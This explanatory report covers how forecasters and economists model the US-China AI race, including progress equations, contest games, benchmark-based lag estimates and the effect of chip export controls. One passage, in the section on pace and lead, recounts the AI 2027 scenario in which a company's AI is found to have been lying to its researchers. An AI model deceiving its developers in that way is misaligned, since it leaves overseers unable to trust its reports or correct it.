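# The US-China AI race: how models treat parity, duplicated effort, export controls and the pace of development

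## What does a model of the US-China AI race contain?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and many American politicians and executives describe them as running a race. Economists, forecasters and philosophers have modeled that race using equations, game theory, or stories with dates and numbers. They want to know what would happen if one country lost access to advanced chips, copied the other's work or decided to slow down. The results follow from the models' inputs, many of which are guesses, and are not measurements of either country.

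A race model needs racers, inputs that they turn into progress, a scale for measuring that progress, and a rule for how one racer's discoveries reach another. If the racers make choices, the model also needs a prize.

### Racers, inputs and a scale

The racers can be countries, companies or both. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has two countries with one research programme each, a leader at the frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date) and a follower behind it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has three competing companies. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes both kinds of rivalry. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with other American companies and with a Chinese one called DeepCent. A model with only one programme per country cannot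 be used to study two American labs that spend months finding the same thing.

The main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train, test and run AI systems. In both of Gan's papers, a developer divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The shares add up to one, so compute used to serve customers is not available for research. These equations have no separate term for human researchers and their algorithms, but other models do. For instance, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

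Gan's capability scale runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses top human experts in every field. The time between them is the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Progress accelerates, so the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and 3 for the second. A given distance on the scale therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. A follower that begins six months behind is only 0.058 below the leader, a distance the leader covers in under a week near the top.

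The literature needs several terms for how far behind a country is. The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower on the capability scale. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader halted. Parity means a calendar lag near zero on some stated measure, and a claim of parity is hard to assess unless the measure is named.

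### The progress law

Gan's papers share one equation for the speed of progress:

speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is the capability reached so far, K is the developer's compute, and x is the share of that compute used for capability research. φ(F) is research productivity, which rises with F because better AI systems help with AI research. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, which determines how much research speeds up when its compute grows. In words, speed equals research productivity times research compute raised to the research elasticity.

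With an elasticity of 0.5, the last part is a square root. A lab at the start of the takeoff period has one unit of compute and puts half of it into research. Gan's calibration sets research productivity at that point at about 0.0175 a month. The square root of 0.5 is 0.707, so the lab advances by 0.0123 a month, or 1.2 percent of the scale. With four units of compute, it would advance by 2.5 percent a month, twice as fast. With three-quarters of a unit, it would advance 13 percent more slowly than with one.

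At a constant 1.2 percent a month, crossing the whole scale would take 81 months. It takes 18 months in the calibration because compute and research productivity both grow. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year, and research productivity rises tenfold between the two milestones. If only productivity rose, the crossing would take about 32 months.

Growth in compute also reduces the effect of restraint. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent cuts speed by 29 percent at any given date and capability, but it delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1 months, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later level.

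Gan assumed the elasticity of 0.5 rather than estimating it, and any argument about chips depends heavily on that number. At an elasticity of 1, a quarter less compute would reduce speed by a quarter, about twice the loss in the example.

### Pace and lead

A policy can change how fast the frontier moves without changing how far ahead the leader is, or the reverse. People who argue about the race often confuse these two outcomes.

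Suppose the leader stands at 100 on some scale and the follower at 94. Both gain 12 points a year, so the follower is six months behind. Then a policy, perhaps an export control on chips, cuts the follower's speed by a quarter. The table shows their positions a year later and adds a case in which a common rule (a limit on research speed that binds every lab) halves both speeds.

| After one year | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
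|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 months |
| Follower slowed by a quarter | 112 | 103 | 9 points | 9 months |
| Both slowed by half | 106 | 100 | 6 points | 12 months |

Slowing the follower adds three months to the lead but does not change the date when someone builds a system at 112. The common rule delays that date by a year. The gap stays at six points, but the calendar lag doubles because the leader now needs a year to cover six points.

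Gan's country model gives the same result with one more part in it, a rule for how knowledge spreads:

follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap

The last term is diffusion, the flow of the leader's knowledge to the follower through papers, open models, staff moves, copying or theft. It closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. When Gan cut the follower's own research speed by 25 percent, catch-up time rose from 12 months to 13.5. The leader's pace could not change, because the leader's equation has no term for the follower.

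So the pace is unchanged because of how Gan wrote the equation, and the result is not evidence of how American companies would behave with a longer lead. They might well behave differently. At the turning point of AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the company has to choose between carrying on and going back to a weaker system. One reason to carry on is that China is only a few months behind. With a two-year lead, the same managers might go back to the weaker system.

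### Three families of model

The oldest family of models comes from the economics of patents. Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) modelled firms competing to invent something first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) applied the idea to AI and showed how the value of winning can weaken a team's reasons to be careful. In these contest games, each racer picks the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do.

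Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, reduced the US-China case to two states. Each either races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field, or pauses. Four numbers describe their situation:

- the capability gap between them;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all);
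- the cost of losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

In one model, a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When each state chooses its best reply to the other, both pause out of self-interest if losing control of AI would be harmful enough.

A game like this can show which incentives are enough to produce a race. It can't show how many months an export control is worth, because it has no timeline and combines compute, research progress and national income into a single number for the gap. Gan's contest among labs does include time, but the 18-month takeoff period for racing labs is an input. Gan tuned the labs' eagerness to win until racing labs chose to put half their compute into research, which is the share that yields 18 months. The model's output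 is the comparison with the 69 months that the same period would last under a common rule.

The second family is quantified scenarios. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it and gives the size of its training runs. The story rests on an estimate of each side's compute, which the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* sets out. Anyone writing a scenario has to make chips, dates, thefts and political decisions fit together, and readers can see where a plausible-sounding step does not follow. But a scenario describes only one of many possible paths, and it does not assign probabilities to its details.

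Modelers also reuse figures from scenarios. Gan took the 18-month takeoff period, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a later worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgment. If Gan's equations and the AI Futures Project's scenarios agree about the size of the lead, their agreement isn't independent evidence.

The remaining family simulates AI speeding up AI research. Two earlier examples, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, split research and development into many tasks and traced how progress quickens as AI takes over more of them. The AI Futures Project's model starts instead from the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It extends the trend in that length until AI can do all of a project's coding, then follows the growth of research taste until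 AI matches the best human researcher. In the last stage, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Across many runs with different settings, this stage sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until more compute arrives.

A simulation can show which assumption a forecast depends on. Its dates deserve less trust, because the AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its parameter values and the rest are intuitive guesses. Between April and December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because it changed how it models AI research and to a lesser extent because of new evidence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8 and puts more than 99 percent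 automation of AI research in late 2032. That date depends on compute and algorithms continuing to improve at current rates, which chip policy might change. The AI Futures Model also follows a single project with no rival, so modelling the US-China race requires adding a follower from another source, such as Gan's equation.

### Do both countries want the same prize?

Contest games and AI 2027 both assume that each country wants to be the first to reach AI of overwhelming capability and to hold the power that comes with it. Many American statements fit this assumption. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. There is less evidence that China has the same goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of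 an AI Race*, judge that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a racing China "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that AI has no finish line and that China is instead competing on adoption, industry and open platforms. Graylin's evidence includes the more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, the more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and China's 54 percent share of the world's new industrial robots. The most telling item is that, after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China,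 Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying them. A government bent on reaching the frontier first would have little reason to restrict those purchases.

The rest of the list is weaker as evidence about aims. Selling a popular chatbot does not stop a company from also chasing the frontier, and American labs do both. Nor is it clear that China leads in adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, sets three surveys side by side:

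- In 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones.
- In March 2025, McKinsey found the two regions level, at 56 percent for Greater China and 57 for North America.
- In November 2025, Microsoft put use among working-age people at 15.4 percent in China and 26.3 in the United States.

There is also direct evidence of frontier ambition. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a road map to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's plan rather than a national programme, but one company is enough in a model where the racers are labs.

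The dispute matters far less for the progress law, which doesn't include motives, than for contest games, where the prize drives every choice. In the progress law, a country that cares mostly about adoption is a follower with a smaller research share, because more of its chips are serving customers. It progresses more slowly but keeps learning from the leader.

Rendall and colleagues also give the main reply to the sceptics, which is that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the belief in a race takes hold. This reply holds only in a game where each side does best by matching the other. Roussel and colleagues find such a region in their model, which they call Trust, where both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but each fears pausing alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so China should already be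 racing, and a change in its beliefs about the other side would make no difference.

Graylin uses a similar game, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or hares separately, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin casts the United States as hunting the stag (superintelligence) while China collects hares. The analogy assumes, without argument, that one country cannot build superintelligence alone, but the point about beliefs does not depend on that assumption. If each country's best reply is to match the other, a shared pause and a shared race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects the other to do. Talk of a race could also have a more direct effect, by persuading Chinese leaders that the prize is as large as Americans claim.

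## How far behind the United States are Chinese models?

The six-month lag in Gan's equations came from forecasters' judgment. Several organisations have instead tested Chinese models and worked out how long ago American developers had models as good. Most of their results for 2026 are between four and eight months. News reports have also described the gap as "weeks", 3 percent and up to nine months, but these figures do not all measure the same thing.

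### From scores to months

Tests of AI models produce scores, so anyone estimating a lag in time has to convert it from a difference in scores. One way is to find when the leader first reached the follower's score. The other is to divide the difference in scores by the number of points the frontier gains in a year.

Kimi K2.5, released by the Beijing company Moonshot on 27 January 2026, was about six months behind the best American model at the time. This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, about 7 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, the best American model, which scored 155.1. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate,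 7 points is six months of progress. Release dates give a similar estimate, since GPT-5, the first American model to reach 148.2, scored 150.0 and came out 5.7 months before Kimi K2.5.

The two methods agree less well for some other models. The lags below come from Epoch's scores as they stood on 1 September 2026.

| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | ECI score | First US model to reach that score | Lag by date | Lag by dividing the gap |
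|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 5.9 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 6.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 months | 10.7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months | 9.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

The estimates differ because the top score increases in jumps. The day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which raised the top score by 3.2 points. If V4 Pro had come out two days earlier, dividing its score gap by the rate of progress at the frontier would have put it 8 months behind instead of 10.7.

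Comparing release dates also has a weakness, because the lag depends on which model is the reference point. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, outscored OpenAI's four-month-old o1-preview but not the full o1, which was five weeks old. The lag is five weeks if counted from the release of the first model better than R1, and four months if counted from the release of the newest model R1 outscored.

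The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K3 a 90 percent interval of 154.7 to 159.7, which means it was anywhere from under three months to seven months behind at release. A lag of "4.4 months" for one model is therefore less exact than it looks, and an average over many models is more reliable.

The same gap in points also represents a different number of months depending on how fast the frontier is improving. Before reasoning models, the frontier gained only 6 points a year, so a 7-point gap equaled 14 months of progress instead of six.

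### What the testers measured

From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To judge this, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. If the open model won in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch treated it as having caught up.

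The average lag under this rule was four months. The rule is generous, because an open model can lose 19 out of 20 comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months at the frontier's recent pace. The same data therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how strict the comparison is.

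The American government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. It borrows a method from school examinations. Each model is a student with an ability θ, each task is a question with a difficulty δ, and

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, then compares the best Chinese model with older American ones.

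By this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch's dates give similar gaps of 8.5 and 6.9 months for the two models, though both sets of estimates may well rely on some of the same public tests.

CAISI has a stake in the comparison. Its parent agency is trying to advance American leadership in AI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. However, it chose its tests for the DeepSeek evaluation before seeing the results, which limits how far it could have steered them. It has also reported shorter lags. For example, it found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released only four months earlier.

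Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion about cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on these tasks.

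The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the cyber frontier even when it was new. The 4-to-7-month range therefore doesn't describe every leading Chinese model. AISI gives the network exercise less weight than its short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on, and because a model can stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

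Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026 and improved on GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. The two institutes did not use these results to estimate how many months behind K3 is.

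The commercial testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the ranking that news reports quote most. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Kimi K3 entered it in third place in July and had fallen to ninth by September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. A rank depends partly on how many models each company releases, so the fall from third to ninth can't be converted into a number of months behind the United States.

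### Three percent and nine months

Two reports from autumn 2026 seemed to contradict each other. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap between American and Chinese models at 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily, the state-owned newspaper that reported these numbers, doesn't name the test behind them. It also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which described the gap as "effectively closed" and put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March.

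These two series cannot be measuring the same thing. If they were, the gap would have shrunk to 2.7 percent by March, grown to 9 percent by May and shrunk again to 3 percent by the autumn. The gap on Epoch's index varied much less. The best Chinese score was 4.4 percent below the best American one in late January, 5 percent below in late May and 3.2 percent below when Kimi K3 came out in July.

A percentage gap is a poor measure because the zero on most of these scales is arbitrary. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 6 percent on Epoch's index and by 37 percent on CAISI's scale, although the two organisations roughly agree about the lag. Kimi K3's gap on Epoch's index was 3.2 percent, which corresponded to more than four months of progress. If Epoch added 100 points to every model's score, the index would work just as well, but that gap would fall to 2 percent.

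The nine-month figure is a projection. Tom's Hardware starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It then suggests the gap could reach nine months if American labs' defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) slow Chinese developers further. The article gives no source or method for the nine-month figure. The closest it comes to a measurement is another estimate by Epoch, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

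It also gives scores from Artificial Analysis, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. In August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were tied at 60, a few points behind the leaders, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis changed its method between August and November and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. K3's successor is unlikely to be 13 points worse than K3, so most of the drop probably comes from the new scale, and the August and November gaps should not be compared directly.

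The choice of measure therefore explains much of the contrast between 3 percent and nine months. On Epoch's index, 3 percent would be a lag of about four months, though this is only a rough guide because Bloomberg may have used a quite different scale. Choosing GLM-5.3 as the Chinese model and Opus 5.5 as the American one raises the lag to six or seven months. The remaining two or three months of the nine come from a forecast about models that nobody had tested.

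Expert judgments vary just as widely. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a Chinese government research academy, described Chinese models as broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use, which is close to what the Western institutes found.

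The boldest claim came from Chow (2026), who wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The South China Morning Post published the article on 22 July, days after new models from Moonshot and from Alibaba, which, as Chow notes, owns the newspaper. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published their cyber results for Kimi K3, which was over four months behind on Epoch's index.

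### What can distort the lag

A test on which most models get almost everything right cannot show how far apart they are. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier, the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 95.5% | 96.4% |
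| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing public code) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 78.0% |

The gap averages about one point across the three mathematics tests but is 36 points on PortBench. Anyone who averages many easy tests with a few hard ones will report a small gap, whatever the underlying difference in ability.

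CAISI's formula corrects for part of this. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. But on a task that DeepSeek's model solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8 percent of the time, so the same difference in ability barely changes the score.

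Developers also prepare for the tests that customers and investors will see. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported and found a lag of eight months. Two of these were PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, and ARC-AGI-2, a partly secret set of visual puzzles on which V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

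Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 gave a similar impression of near-parity. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of those and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

American labs tune their models to benchmarks too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says a subtle form of this is standard at a remarkable number of labs, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks where they lag. It says Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because scores directly affect its share price. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than closed ones. Both points suggest that public scores understate how far Chinese models lag, but neither is enough to reliably estimate by how many months.

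Small choices in running a test can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Some Chinese models may score higher partly because they were trained on outputs copied from American models. A model that learned to solve a problem from another model's answers can still solve it, but its skill may be narrower than its score would indicate. The Decoder offers distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on the hardest exploits. A short lag that depends on copying is also a poor measure of how fast a developer would advance without models to copy.

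Epoch notes that leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch can also score only models with enough public results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, is missing from Epoch's series of frontier models, even though it scored 57 percent on a test of writing software exploits, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Chinese labs hold models back too, as when Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

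The public lag differs from the real one if American and Chinese labs wait different lengths of time before releasing finished models. For example, if American labs wait four months and Chinese labs wait one, a public lag of five months means a real lag of eight. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual figures. This uncertainty matters for AI 2027 because the race it describes is between systems that the companies use internally.

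Using open-weight models as a proxy for Chinese models can make the estimated gap too small or too large. Before 2025, many of the best open models were American. In July 2024, Meta's largest Llama model scored 129.0 on Epoch's index, while the best Chinese model at the time scored 125.3. This helps explain why Epoch found that open models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed by seven months over nearly the same period.

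By 2026 the leading open models were Chinese, but some of China's leading models were closed. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an online service. In May 2026 its successor, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 2.6 points higher than the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, a difference of about two months. An estimate based only on open models could have overstated China's lag at that time.

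Measuring the gap by one company's models can mislead in the same way. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6 was 5 months behind the United States, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind. As recently as November 2025, CAISI itself had considered another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the Chinese leader.

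### Which kinds of parity exist?

Chinese developers have reached parity on school mathematics and are close to it on multiple-choice science, but these tests no longer separate the best models from the rest. Similarly, SemiAnalysis describes how an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, three months after OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models. V3 scored 133 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o1, released nine days before V3, scored 143.

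Chinese models are at least competitive with American ones on price. In AISI's tests, tasks that both models could solve reliably cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Opus 4.5 was an expensive older model. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

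China is ahead in open-weight models, where Kimi K3.1 Pro led in November 2026. Chinese models are also popular with developers who choose freely among suppliers. In the month before China Daily's report, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers are a small part of the market, and they may choose models for price as much as ability.

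Epoch and CAISI both put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones in overall capability. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but did not bring it near zero. The gap is larger on long cyberattacks and on writing the most dangerous exploits. It is unknown whether the labs' internal models are closer together or further apart than their public ones.

In the race models, parity would matter most in AI research, because Gan's takeoff period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. None of CAISI's tests measures this directly. The closest is PortBench, which uses hidden test cases to check how well a model rebuilds a working program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on it in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, had scored 60 percent.

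## How do models turn a shortage of chips into months of delay?

In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast that China would stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The forecast, which underlies AI 2027, is based on a count of chips that gave the United States five times as many as China. To turn that advantage into a lag in months, a forecaster first has to work out how much compute each side puts into a single project, then convert the ratio between the two projects' compute into time.

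### The estimate behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's chips suitable for advanced AI, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found almost the same national shares in a survey of large computing clusters.

The forecasters expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending roughly a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips, and the forecasters tentatively estimated that export controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for them. Together, these figures mean that China was adding about a sixth as much compute as the United States. It already had about a fifth as much, so the ratio would change slowly.

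No developer trains a model on all of a country's chips. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15 percent of the world's total and used some of it for things other than AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. In AI 2027, China starts to pool its labs' chips in 2026 and ends up with one national project holding 10 percent of world compute. American companies stay separate, but the largest grows to 15 or 20 percent. The leading American project therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as its Chinese rival.

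The AI Futures Project considers this generous to China. It assumes that Washington continues to enforce export controls poorly, China pools nearly all its chips within about a year, and the United States barely pools any. Dropping any of these assumptions widens the American lead.

### From chips to months

The AI Futures Project doesn't give a formula that converts a compute ratio of 1.5 or 2 into a delay of three to six months. The progress law in Gan's papers, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, can supply one. If two projects put the same share of their compute into research and learn nothing from each other, the one behind works at 82 percent of the leader's speed with two-thirds of the leader's compute, and at 71 percent with half.

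If the projects start level, the slower one falls further behind each year, but the lag has a limit. In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months, so a follower with half the leader's compute has today what the leader had six months ago. Its lag approaches six months and stays there. More generally:

long-run lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

The research elasticity cancels out of this formula. When the elasticity is low, a shortage of chips slows the follower less, but each new chip also helps it catch up less.

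The table applies the progress law to whole countries, to the projects in AI 2027, and to DeepSeek and Google as of 2025.

| Follower and leader | Shares of world compute | Follower's relative research speed | Lag after one year | Long-run lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 15% and 75% | 45% | 5.6 months | 14 months |
| Pooled Chinese project and smaller US leader | 10% and 15% | 82% | 1.7 months | 3.5 months |
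| Pooled Chinese project and larger US leader | 10% and 20% | 71% | 2.7 months | 6 months |
| DeepSeek and Google | 1% and 15% | 26% | 8 months | 23 months |

The long-run lag for the pooled project, 3.5 to 6 months, is close to the AI Futures Project's forecast. Most of the difference between the rows comes from how concentrated the chips are. If DeepSeek's share rose from 1 percent to 10 percent because China pooled its chips, its long-run lag behind Google would fall by 20 months. Doubling its compute would cut the lag by only six months.

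The lag also depends on how fast compute grows. Gan's six-month doubling time fits the largest American labs, since OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips worldwide doubles every nine months. At that rate, the pooled project's long-run lag would be 5 to 9 months. The leading labs' compute can grow faster than the industry's only until they use most of its chips, so the same shortage may eventually cause a longer delay.

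DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026, far less than the 23 months in the table. DeepSeek may have had more than 1 percent of world compute by then, and Google doesn't use all its chips to develop frontier models. DeepSeek could also learn from other labs, which the calculation rules out.

Gan's calibration relies heavily on that kind of learning. At the same level of capability, his follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. If compute alone explained that gap, the follower would have one fifty-eighth of the leader's compute, far less than AI 2027 gives China. Compute still matters a great deal. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch a halted leader, compared with 12 months in the baseline.

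The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, uses a simpler rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He writes that ten times as much compute gives a lead of about one to two years. The long-run formula gives 20 months for the same ratio. Alexander's rule gives a lag of two to seven months for the projects in AI 2027, so he and the AI Futures Project roughly agree on how long a lead a given compute ratio gives.

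Alexander and the AI Futures Project forecast different lags because Alexander compares countries, while the AI Futures Project compares AI projects. Alexander expected China to be one to two years behind even if it smuggled chips and stole American advances. Most tests in 2026 found a lag of four to eight months, which is closer to the AI Futures Project's forecast. But the short lag could come from copying rather than from pooled chips, so the tests don't confirm the AI Futures Project's reasoning.

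Ratios also depend heavily on whether they count all of a country's chips or only those it adds in a year. Alexander put the American advantage in total compute at ten to one. He also cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. The progress law uses total compute, so a 31-to-1 advantage in new chips would take years to have its full effect.

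### Building a model and running it

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the main benefit of extra compute is running more AI, rather than building a better model. RAND put the American share of world compute at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, and predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. It compared a country short of chips to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make an excellent product, but only in small numbers. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many AI "employees".

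Chinese models did not catch up with US models in 2025, at least on Epoch's index. But the progress law supports the rest of RAND's argument, because a chip shortage reduces the number of AI workers more than it slows research. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute can run a tenth as many copies of the same model, but its research is still 32 percent as fast as the leader's.

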